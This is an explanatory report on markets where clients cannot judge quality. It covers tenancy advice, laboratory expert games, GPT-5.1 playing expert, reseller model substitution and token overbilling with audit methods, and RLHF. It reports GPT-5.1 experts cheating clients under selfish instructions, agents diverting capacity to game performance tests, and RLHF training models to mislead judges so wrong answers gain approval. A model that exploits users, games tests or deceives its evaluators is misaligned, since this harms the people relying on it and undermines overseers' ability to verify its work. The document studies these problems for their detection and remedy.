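The comparison shows that a monitor needs a reason to act on what she finds. A tenant who spots a mistake in an AI's advice about her own case is in the same position as the unpaid labourer. If she also takes the trouble to report the mistake to the provider, most of the benefit goes to other people, as it would for a villager who complained about the rocks. The comparison does not show that official monitors are always better than the people affected, because the two interventions differed in strength. One made an audit 25 times as likely, while the other raised attendance at a meeting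 by about 15 people.

### A market for treatments that clients cannot judge

The villagers could see that they had a road, but some clients do not know what they needed. Economists study this harder case with a simple market game. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways an expert can cheat. Suppose a tenant with an eviction notice needs either a standard letter or a full defence in court, and only the solicitor can tell which.

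- Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. The tenant needed a defence, but the solicitor sent the letter.
- Overtreatment means doing more than the problem required, such as preparing a defence when a letter would have been enough.
- Overcharging means billing for work that the expert did not do. The solicitor sends the letter and charges for a defence.

The game has four experts and four clients. A client's problem is small or large with equal probability, and she does not know which. Each expert first posts a price for a small treatment and a price for a large one, both whole numbers from 1 to 11. Clients compare the prices and either choose an expert or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. The expert then learns the size of the problem, picks a treatment and charges one of his two prices. A small treatment costs him 2 and solves only small problems, while a large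 one costs him 6 and solves both. The client gains 10 if he solves her problem and nothing otherwise, and she pays him either way.

If experts treat every client correctly, a treatment costs 4 on average and creates a benefit of 10. Each client therefore adds 6 to the total income of the market, and four clients add 24. Prices only divide this income between experts and clients.

Without any rules, a selfish expert always gives the small treatment and charges the large price. Clients who understand this expect him to solve their problem half the time, which is worth 5 to them. At a large price of *P* they expect to earn 5 − *P*, so they will enter only if *P* is at most 3.4. Competition pushes *P* down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves the expert a profit. Each client then earns 2 and the expert earns 1 per client, for a total of 12 across four clients. The missing 12 is lost to undertreatment,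 because on average two of the four clients have large problems and pay for a treatment that doesn't solve them.

Now suppose the client can see which treatment she received, but still not which one she needed. The expert can no longer overcharge her, but he still prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup. At prices of 3 and 7, he earns 1 from either. The theory assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating is honest, so the client expects every problem to be solved at an average price of 5, and she earns 5. An expert who makes one treatment more profitable can offer her earnings of at most 3, so he loses his customers. To avoid this, selfish experts post prices that remove their own incentive to cheat, and total income is 24.

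A liability rule requires the expert to solve the problem. He still charges the price of the large treatment every time, because nobody can see what he did. But he has no reason to use a large treatment on a small problem, so his average cost is 4, and competition brings the price to 5. The client again earns 5 and the expert 1. The overcharging harms nobody overall, because clients expect it and competition has already lowered the price.

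| Rule | Small price / large price | Client earns | Expert earns per client | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any / 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Client sees the treatment | 3 / 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Expert must solve the problem | any / 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

In this theory, a client does not need to understand her problem as long as she can see what the expert did and work out what his prices give him an incentive to do.

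### How people played the game

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 participants. They independently varied whether experts were liable, whether clients could see the treatment, whether clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds, and whether clients could choose among several experts. Liability greatly improved the outcome, as predicted. Making the treatment visible had at best a minor effect, contrary to the theory. Letting clients recognise experts also made little difference. Competition lowered prices and brought more clients into the market, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because experts often gave insufficient treatment.

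In markets where clients could choose among experts, people were neither as selfish nor as calculating as the theory assumes. Without any rules, experts undertreated 73% of large problems. Purely selfish experts would have undertreated all of them, so about a quarter of these clients received honest treatment that no incentive in the game explains. Clients entered 73% of the time at an average price of 5.35, far above the 3.4 at which they should stay out according to the theory. They trusted experts somewhat too much, earning an average of 1.21 per round when they would have earned 1.6 by staying out.

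Reputation works better when clients can judge the result. In experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, buyers learned the quality of a good after buying it. Letting buyers recognise sellers improved efficiency, and a buyer's own experience worked as well as a full record of every seller's past choices. A client whose problem is solved after she paid for a large treatment learns much less from her own experience, because her problem may have been small all along.

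In the laboratory, the software did not allow a liable expert to undertreat, so the experiment shows what liability achieves when enforcement is perfect. Outside the laboratory, a client of a lawyer or an AI provider has to notice that her problem remains unsolved and prove that the provider was at fault. The result may therefore not hold for clients who have a right to sue but cannot tell when to use it.

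### GPT-5.1 as expert and client

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 play both expert and client. They first simulated 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and expert objective. They then simulated 16-round markets, 15 for each of 16 further combinations. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B". Erlei and Meub gave some experts no objective, which the paper treats as the model's default. They told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, or to maximise the two players' joint payoff.

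In the one-round markets without rules, clients stayed out unless the experts had the joint-payoff instruction. Staying out was sensible, because the other experts posted large prices of 7 or 8, and all but those told to be fair planned to cheat every client. Liability brought every client into the market, whichever of the four objectives the experts had.

When clients could see the treatment, they did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Default experts charged about 4 and 7 on average, which made the small treatment more profitable. A client who worked this out would expect to earn 1 and stay away, but every client entered. Selfish experts charged about 5 and 9, which made both treatments equally profitable and should have reassured clients, yet no client entered. The clients seem to have responded to how high the prices were rather than to the incentives those prices gave the expert.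 They were still right not to trust the selfish experts, who meant to undertreat them even though honesty would have cost the experts nothing.

Prices fell over 16 rounds, and most clients entered the market under every objective. The amount of fraud varied closely with the instructions. The next table shows the share of large problems that experts undertreated in these longer markets, alongside the human results under the same rules.

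| Rules | People | GPT-5.1, no objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Client recognises experts | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Client sees the treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |

Fraud by human experts fell by half when clients could both see the treatment and recognise the expert. The same two rules had almost no effect on the default and selfish models. Erlei and Meub conclude that visible treatment strongly improved efficiency for people, whereas the 2011 paper calls its effect minor at best. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because on Erlei and Meub's measure, visible treatment raised the efficiency of the human markets from 13% to 34%, a large relative gain but still far below the 100% that theory predicted. They also looked only at markets with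 competing experts, while the 2011 paper summarises markets with and without competition.

The results on total income are less reliable. Letting clients recognise experts appeared to reduce total income from $244 to $156 in selfish markets and raise it from $234 to $322 in default markets. But an expert who always gives the small treatment solves only small problems, so his and his client's combined income depends on how many clients happen to have small problems. The reported prices and profits imply that selfish experts solved 69% of their clients' problems when clients could not recognise them and 48% when they could, while default experts solved 63% and 77%. With nearly universal undertreatment, all four figures should be close to 50%. (The same calculation for the human markets gives 64%, which is what 73% undertreatment should produce.) The mix of problems therefore seems to have differed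 between the simulated markets, which could explain most or all of the apparent effect of reputation on income.

The paper's comparison of efficiency with human markets also needs care, because its measure subtracts what players would have earned by staying out. Human experts who served nobody received 1.6, while simulated experts received nothing. Without rules or reputation, the paper rates the default markets at 47% and the human markets at 13%. Before the subtraction, one expert and one client together earned 3.65 per round in the default markets and 3.57 in the human markets.

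The fraud rates do not depend on these problems, and the pattern of fraud matters for AI markets. Some human experts are honest and others are not, so a client who leaves one may find a better one. But copies of one model with the same instructions nearly all cheated or nearly all behaved well. Most clients did not leave a fraudulent copy, and those who left would usually have found another like it. In the selfish markets where clients could recognise experts, clients earned $55 over 16 rounds, when they could have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

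These experiments are weak evidence about how a chatbot treats its users. They tested one model, which OpenAI has since superseded, and every version of the instructions told it to act as a participant in the game and find a strategy. A model playing a role in an abstract market may behave differently when a worried tenant asks it for help. The experiments are better evidence that one sentence of instructions, hidden from the client, can determine whether a model exploits her.

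Good behaviour was sometimes unprofitable. Experts with the joint-payoff instruction set their prices so low that they lost about $60 per market over the 16 rounds, which no firm could sustain. Experts told to be fair did better, and when clients could see the treatment, these experts earned more than default or selfish experts did under the same rules. But every expert in a given market had the same instruction, so these simulations do not show whether fair experts would win customers from selfish ones.

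### Experts who disclose what their model is told to do

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an earlier set of one-round experiments that put different kinds of expert in the same market. It first compared human experts with language models when the clients were people. Unless experts were liable, people were less willing to approach the models, and the markets were generally less efficient. The models still earned more than human experts, at the clients' expense. Giving a model data from earlier human markets helped in one case, where clients could see the treatment. The model then set prices consistent with theory and attracted more clients, but it undertreated them on a large scale.

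Erlei then let human experts delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to a model. Most did, and more did so when they could choose the model's objective. The two most popular objectives by far were maximising the joint payoff and maximising the expert's own. When clients could see the objective, they chose experts whose models maximised the joint payoff over those whose models maximised the expert's own and those who did not use a model. This made the market more efficient than one with only human experts, even without liability or visible treatment. The gain disappeared when clients could not see the objective.

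The disclosure addresses adverse selection. A human expert may intend to be honest but cannot prove it, and a dishonest competitor can make the same promise. But somebody can inspect the instructions given to a model. Clients could compare the disclosed objectives even when they could not evaluate a single treatment, and this was enough to make honesty profitable.

For disclosure to work outside the laboratory, the disclosed instruction must be the real one, and the model must follow it. The experimenter guaranteed that the instruction was real here, but Erlei notes that some regulation may be needed before clients have reason to believe such statements. GPT-5.1 largely followed its instructions in the market game, where both the treatment and its consequences were defined in advance. But telling a model to serve a tenant's interests does not give it a correct understanding of tenancy law.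 Disclosure can therefore help a client avoid an expert who intends to exploit her, but it does much less to protect her from an expert's honest mistakes.

### Whether experts treat informed clients better

If experts can cheat because clients are ignorant, clients who know more should get better service. There is good evidence that experts respond to money when clients cannot judge them. Dulleck and colleagues review studies in which the frequency of Caesarean deliveries varied with how much more insurers paid for them than for normal births. In Japan, where many doctors both prescribe and sell drugs, doctors' markups influenced what they prescribed even after the researcher controlled for patients' health. In another study, mechanics inspected cars under warranty differently from other cars. However, none of these studies compares informed clients with uninformed ones.

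A Swiss study cited in the same review found that an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If the two groups were equally healthy and doctors' families had exactly the operations they needed, a quarter of everyone else's operations would have been unnecessary. Both assumptions are doubtful. Doctors may be healthier than average, or more reluctant to lose working time to surgery. They may also refuse operations that a surgeon would recommend to anyone, in which case their knowledge helps them without changing what the surgeon recommends.

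The payoffs of the market game show how much this second effect could achieve by itself. Suppose there are no rules, experts are entirely selfish, and clients learn the size of their problem before they choose. Those with small problems enter, pay 3 and earn 7. Those with large problems know that the expert will undertreat them, so they stay out and earn 1.6. An average market, with two clients of each kind, then has a total income of 19.2, compared with 12 when clients do not know the size of their problem. Clients are much better off, even though experts are no more honest and the large problems remain unsolved.

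Experiments that gave clients more information have had mixed results. Erlei cites a field experiment on repairs by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, in which customers' ability to diagnose the fault did not improve outcomes, although online ratings did. He also cites a laboratory experiment by Schneider, Meub and Bizer, in which better-informed consumers raised total welfare but high-risk consumers lost money. A customer who can diagnose a fault knows what repair she needs, but that does not let her verify that it was done or give her any power over the repairer if it was not. Ratings can affect the repairer's future business even when his current customer knows nothing about repairs.

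A tenant who brings a solicitor an AI's diagnosis of her case is like the customer with the self-diagnosed fault. A correct diagnosis may let her refuse unnecessary work, but she may have to pay for the time the solicitor spends correcting a wrong one.

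## What providers gain by hidden savings, and whether careful users protect the rest

Like the customer with the self-diagnosed fault, the buyer of an AI service may know exactly what she wants and still be unable to verify that she got it. She chooses a model by name and receives text, and she cannot tell from the text which model wrote it or how much computation went into it. Providers usually charge programmers and businesses by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. A provider can make money at the customer's expense in three hidden ways:

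- It can answer with a cheaper model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sells a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but runs the version with 70 billion, or a compressed copy.
- It can spend less computation on each answer, by cutting short the model's reasoning or dropping the early part of a long conversation.
- It can pad the bill with tokens that the model never read or wrote.

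The first two are forms of undertreatment and the third is overcharging. A customer who pays a flat monthly fee does not need to worry about padding, but her provider saves money on every token it does not generate for her.

### Audits of resold models

Audits so far have mostly covered resellers, because an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the model developer's. This comparison cannot show whether developers cut corners for their own customers.

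Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of them, with eight models each. The researchers asked each of the 24 combinations a fixed set of questions and compared the style of the answers with "fingerprints" of known models. In 11 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model on sale. Two services sold GPT-5 but gave answers that resembled those of GLM-4, a small open model. Two sold DeepSeek's reasoning model, but the answers looked like those of the version that does not reason before answering. When the researchers tried the method on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

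Some of the mismatches are hard to explain as savings. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The sharpest fall in quality came with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprints of all three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one did so only loosely. Either the resellers had changed something other than the model, such as its instructions or settings, or the fingerprint missed a substitution.

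Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, half of which charged less than the official price. For each model they chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten others sold at least one model whose accuracy differed significantly from the official version's. A gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample was not random. The worst reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% correctly, compared with 100% for the official version.

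When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six resellers failed again, three no longer failed, and two failed for the first time. One of these two charged the official price. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so an older model may have been handling part of its traffic. But failing the test does not prove substitution. One reseller that failed both times seemed to pass requests through a coding tool, which could have changed the answers without any change of model. The other new failure came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

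A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is much harder to catch. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the test always detected a reseller that passed a quarter of its Astra requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4% of the time when the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, allows for settings that honest providers vary, and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, it caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time when they wrote a tenth of the answers. Under ordinary settings, it never caught one substitute, an earlier version of the advertised model. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees, but the auditor has to run the advertised model herself,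 which rules out models whose developers keep the parameters secret.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, looked for dropped text as well as substitution. They held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference, changed it halfway through and asked for it at the end. Among ten resellers, they found lost memory, silent substitution and charges that differed from the announced prices. A reseller that drops the early turns saves tokens on every later turn, but the user might lose important facts, such as the date on an eviction notice that a tenant mentioned in the first turn.

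### Bills that customers cannot check

The same audit by Wu and colleagues shows how a bill can look correct and still be too high. A question that counted as 36 input tokens on the official service counted as more than 4,400 at three of the cheap resellers. Five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens per request for at least one model. The researchers could read account balances at six services, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. Only one of these six was among the five that reported large extra amounts, and it charged for them. The extra tokens may have been real, since resellers can add hidden instructions to every request, but a customer who multiplies the reported tokens by the price will find no error either way.

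Providers can also overstate the number of tokens in an output. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats billing by the token as a principal-agent problem, because a provider earns more by reporting more tokens and only the provider sees how the model produced the text. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, explain that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. If a model writes "Morocco" as one token, the provider can claim that it used three, and the customer sees the same word.

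As a remedy, they propose an auditor who knows the model's probability of choosing each token. She estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text and compares this with the number billed. She keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the provider bills more tokens than expected and falls when it bills fewer. She accuses the provider if the score passes 20, which keeps the risk of accusing an honest provider below 5%. In simulations with several padding strategies, she needed fewer than about 70 answers to catch a dishonest provider.

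Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and providers charge for this reasoning but show customers at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request with 2,624 hidden tokens, and according to *CoIn* (2025), hidden tokens often make up most of the cost. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could either misstate the count or fill the reasoning with cheap, irrelevant text, which an accurate count would not reveal. *CoIn* proposes that a third party check both the number of tokens and their relevance, and its method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in experiments. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed receipts for services that make many calls on a customer's behalf, because a bill might count one genuine call twice. These papers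 show that padding would be profitable and how to detect it, but they are not evidence that any developer does it.

### Paying for quality instead of tokens

If charging by the token rewards waste, a customer could pay for results. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a firm that does a job with an AI model for a principal who sees the quality of the result but not how the firm produced it. If the firm spends *x* tokens, quality is

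*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)).

*M* is the highest percentage of correct answers the model can reach, and *k* determines how quickly it approaches *M* as tokens are added. Each token adds less than the one before. The firm receives a share *α* of the value of the work and pays *c* per token, measured in units of the value of one percentage point of quality. The firm stops adding tokens when the next one would cost more than its share of the improvement.

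The result depends on the cost ratio *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*), the cost of the first token divided by the quality it adds. If the firm's share of the value, *α*, is less than *τ*, the firm does nothing, because even the first token would lose it money. Above that, it delivers quality *M*(1 − *τ*/*α*). A larger share improves the work but leaves the principal less of the value, and she does best by offering *α* = √*τ*.

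Suppose *M* is 90 and *τ* is 0.04. The best share for the principal to give the firm is then 0.2, and quality is 72. A firm that kept the full value of its work would deliver 86.4, which is the first best, the quality that maximises the value of the work minus the cost of computation. The principal could get this quality by raising the firm's share to 1, but then she would keep nothing. At her best share, the firm always uses exactly half as many tokens as the first best requires.

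The firm can also choose between models, and it uses the better one only if the firm's share is above a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson compared two sizes of Llama 3.2 on mathematics problems. The smaller model could reach 50% and the larger one 82%, at four times the cost per token. The threshold was 0.37 in theory and 0.41 in a simulation where the firm learned by trial and error. A principal who offers less gets the smaller model, so she may have to offer more than √*τ*.

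All of this depends on somebody being able to measure quality. The paper first assumes that measuring is free, then shows that a fixed cost does not change the best share, though the principal will not sign the contract if the cost exceeds what she would otherwise keep (57.6 in this example). In both versions the measurement is accurate. Suppose instead that a tenant counts every answer as right unless she finds an error in it. With a detection rate of *d*, she sees a quality of 100 − *d*(100 − *q*), and each point of real improvement raises the firm's pay by only *αd*. The table applies this extension of the model, which is not from the paper, to the example with a share of 0.2.

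| Detection rate | True quality | Quality the tenant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 |

When the tenant notices fewer errors, the firm's work gets worse but looks better to her. At a detection rate of 0.2, the firm has no reason to spend anything, yet she pays it 16. A real tenant would notice an empty page, so zero spending should be read as the least work that still produces a convincing letter. A contract that pays for quality therefore suits a business customer that can test the output against known answers, but it could leave the tenant worse off than a flat fee.

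### Reputation when users miss errors

A provider may also do careful work to keep its customers. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model resellers that buy answers from AI developers, check them and sell them on. Users cannot see how much effort *e* a reseller puts into checking. They keep buying until they receive a false answer, and then they leave for good. An unchecked answer is false with probability *h*₀, and effort lowers this to *h* = *h*₀e^(−*βe*), where *β* measures how well checking works. The reseller pays the developer *k* per answer and spends *c*(*e*) on checking. It values income in the next period at *δ* times income today. For the threat of losing the customer to outweigh the savings from not checking, the price has to be at least

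*p* = *k* + *c*(*e*)(1 + *R*), where *R* = [1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)] / [*δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)].

*R* is a markup on the cost of checking. It gives the reseller something to lose and, like the miner's bonus, is an agency rent.

In the paper's example, a correct answer is worth 1 to a low-stakes user and 3 to a high-stakes user, while a false one loses them 1.5 and 10 respectively. Every reseller offers both the same service, and competition leads it to choose the one that is best for users on average. Resellers therefore take more care as the share of high-stakes users rises. Once that share passes about a quarter, they also switch to a more expensive AI model that is wrong 13% of the time before checking, instead of 20%. Low-stakes users get more reliable answers as a result but have to pay for them, and care stops rising at the point where any more would make these users stop buying.

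The threat works because users in the model notice every false answer. This is a reasonable assumption for a wrong train time but not for tenancy law. It is easy to relax, although Iyidogan and Ozkes do not do so, and the calculations in the rest of this discussion of reputation are new. If users notice only a share *d* of false answers, and the others harm them just as much, the markup becomes

*R* = [(1 − *δ*)/*d* + *δh*] / [*δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)].

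With the paper's parameters (*h*₀ = 0.2, *k* = 0.05, *β* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.95 and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/8), an effort of 1 costs 0.125 and cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. The service is then worth 0.75 to a low-stakes user and 1.71 to a high-stakes user. The price needed to sustain that effort rises as users notice less:

| Share of false answers noticed | Price that sustains an effort of 1 |
|---|---|
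| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |

When users notice one false answer in ten, the price exceeds what the service is worth to a low-stakes user. She is priced out once *d* falls below about 0.14, and a high-stakes user is priced out below about 0.05. Checking costs the same in every row. The extra money only makes each customer valuable enough for the reseller to fear losing her, even though she rarely has a reason to leave.

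These prices are probably too low, because the paper's condition compares the promised effort only with no effort. A reseller could also check half as carefully, and preventing that takes a price of about 0.72 even if users notice everything. Reputation is therefore a fragile protection in this model, and it weakens where a tenant needs it most.

The outlook is better if some users notice every false answer, the rest notice none, and the reseller never learns which is which. Both groups then get the same care. The markup is the original one divided by the share of users who notice. If a third of users notice, the price is 0.74, which low-stakes users are barely willing to pay. If all users have high stakes, it is enough for about one in eight to notice.

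### Whether careful buyers protect the others

Economists have long debated whether an informed minority can protect everyone else in this way. Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz's *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977) models a market in which some shoppers know every shop's price and others choose a shop at random. If enough shoppers are informed, every shop charges the low price. If too few are, some shops survive by charging a high price to the uninformed shoppers who happen to walk in. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde (1979) concluded that regulators should ask whether enough buyers compare offers, not whether every buyer is informed.

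Mark Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015) distinguishes markets where informed buyers help uninformed ones from markets where uninformed buyers subsidise informed ones. In the second kind, for example, a bank may offer free accounts because some customers pay heavy overdraft fees, so customers who avoid the fees have little reason to want the practice to end.

With AI, whether careful customers protect the rest depends mostly on whether everyone gets the same service. Suppose a provider earns 4 on each customer and could save 1 by quietly using a cheaper model. Some customers would notice and leave. If the provider has to treat everyone alike, the cheaper model is more profitable only if fewer than a fifth of all customers would leave. If it can give the good model to those who would notice and the cheaper one to everyone else, it loses nobody and still saves money, so the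 careful customers protect only themselves, however many there are.

An AI provider can treat customers differently more easily than a shop can charge two people different prices for the same tin of soup. It sees each customer's questions, subscription and history, and can direct each request to a different model. It could often tell a lawyer's question about eviction from a tenant's by the wording, and the technology would let it serve the two differently, though whether models do so is an empirical question. A provider that later discovers an error in an answer can also see who complained and who kept paying. Wu and colleagues warn of the same difficulty for auditors, because a reseller may behave differently if it recognises a test.

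Even if every customer gets the same service, informed customers protect the uninformed only from faults that the informed would notice. A large law firm that tests a model on English contracts has no reason to care how well the model knows Danish rent law, so its complaints may improve the model for other firms and do nothing for Elmfelt. The theory is also about prices, which any shopper can learn by looking, whereas a careful AI user may check every answer and still catch few of the faults.

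Evidence on contract terms suggests that the informed minority can be very small. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, far below any share in the examples above, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. The finding applies to the terms in which an AI provider limits its responsibility for mistakes. It does not carry over directly to the quality of answers, because people probably care more about accuracy than about a licence.

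### Liability for AI errors

If customers do not leave over bad answers, courts could make the provider pay for them. Liability worked well in the laboratory markets, but enforcement there was perfect. If only one harmful error in ten leads to compensation, a provider that pays for the full harm in those cases still pays for only a tenth of the total. Courts would have to set damages at ten times the harm to give the provider as much reason to take care as if it paid for every error, and they rarely award that much.

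The outcomes of early cases depended heavily on the kind of error. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Moffatt learned of the error when the airline refused his claim, and he had a screenshot of the conversation. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The journalist who received the answer had checked it and did not believe it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Such warnings leave verification to users, including those who cannot do it.

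The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and eases the problem of proof. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. A tenant who pays rent she did not owe, or settles for too little, would need another legal basis for a claim.

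Collective claims may do more for people who cannot judge the answers they receive. If one customer discovers a padded bill or a substituted model and can sue on behalf of everyone affected, a few informed customers protect the rest, even where the provider had tailored its service to keep those few from noticing. This works best for uniform practices such as billing. Bad legal advice harms each tenant differently, so a court would have to examine the cases one by one.

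Liability can also distort what a provider offers, because a provider that pays for wrong answers but not for unhelpful ones has reason to refuse difficult questions or add so many warnings that the answer is hard to find. This is another case of the multitask problem. The tenant who cannot afford a solicitor would be harmed most.

### What market prices can discipline

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) asks whether markets restrain AI agents when their owners cannot control them directly. The agents in this model work inside firms rather than selling answers to consumers. Each divides its firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software the owner wanted. It behaves as if it valued both the firm's profit and a score for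 the unauthorised task.

Price changes limit diversion somewhat, even when nobody detects it. When agents everywhere divert capacity, less is left for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agent gives some weight to profit, it diverts less than it would if wages had stayed the same.

By contrast, a second effect increases diversion. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the probability *q* of a common loss, which leaves every firm with a fraction *ρ* of its income. An agent therefore counts profit at 1 − *q* + *ρq* of its face value, but still counts its score in full. With a 20% chance of losing half of all income, for example, profit counts at 90%. More diversion makes useful work less attractive, which encourages further diversion. The economy can then settle in either of two states,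 one with little diversion and high profits, the other with a lot of diversion and low profits. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single state with fairly little diversion. This exercise helps explore Pinter's model but does not measure real agents.

The discipline in this model depends on an agent that already cares about its owner's profit. It doesn't help a customer whose provider profits from using a cheaper model or running up a longer bill, because the provider's pursuit of profit causes the poor service. Verification is also still necessary. When all firms in the model spend more on it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms together moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification. A single firm has too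 little reason to do so, because most of the reduction in common risk would benefit others.

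## What a model learns from judges who miss its errors

Competition and liability affect the provider, which decides how to train its model. Weak verification can do further damage during training, because the people who judge the model's answers, like its users, miss errors.

### How approval becomes a reward

Human-feedback training usually starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate a set of good answers. It continues in three steps:

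1. People judge many of the model's answers, either by rating each one or by choosing the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking a person about every new answer would cost too much.
3. The first model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

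None of these steps measures whether an answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an answer's correctness, its approval by a person with limited time, and its score from the reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the score, but it makes answers more correct only to the extent that the judges' approval depends on correctness.

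Suppose a tenant asks whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating, in a place where the law does not allow this. The model can give two answers. The right one says that she probably can't and should get advice first. It sounds hesitant, and 60% of judges approve of it. The wrong one confidently tells her to stop paying. Judges who spot the mistake reject it, while 90% of those who miss the mistake approve. If a fraction *d* of judges spot the mistake, the wrong answer's average reward is 0.9(1 − *d*).

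When judges catch 20% of these mistakes, they approve the wrong answer 72% of the time and the right one 60%, so training favours the wrong one. If the model went from giving each answer half the time to giving only the wrong one, approval would rise from 66% to 72% while correctness fell from 50% to zero. Training favours the right answer only if judges catch more than a third of such mistakes. Hiring more judges of the same kind would not help, because the reward model would only get better at predicting the same mistaken verdicts.

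Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose a model is equally likely to invent a citation, which judges catch 80% of the time, or to overlook a defence, which they catch 4% of the time. If judges still approve 90% of the answers whose errors they miss, they approve 18% of answers with an invented citation and 86% of those with an overlooked defence. Training will tend to remove the invented citations and leave the overlooked defences. The advice gets better, but the share of errors that judges catch falls from 42% towards 4%, even though they are as careful as before.

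### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two small models, each with seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests, out of an average of 34 per problem.

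They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training. Judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced each output. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
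|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first row, the judges' detection rate fell from 59% to about 35%, and 58.5% of all their verdicts after training were wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort does not explain the decline, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

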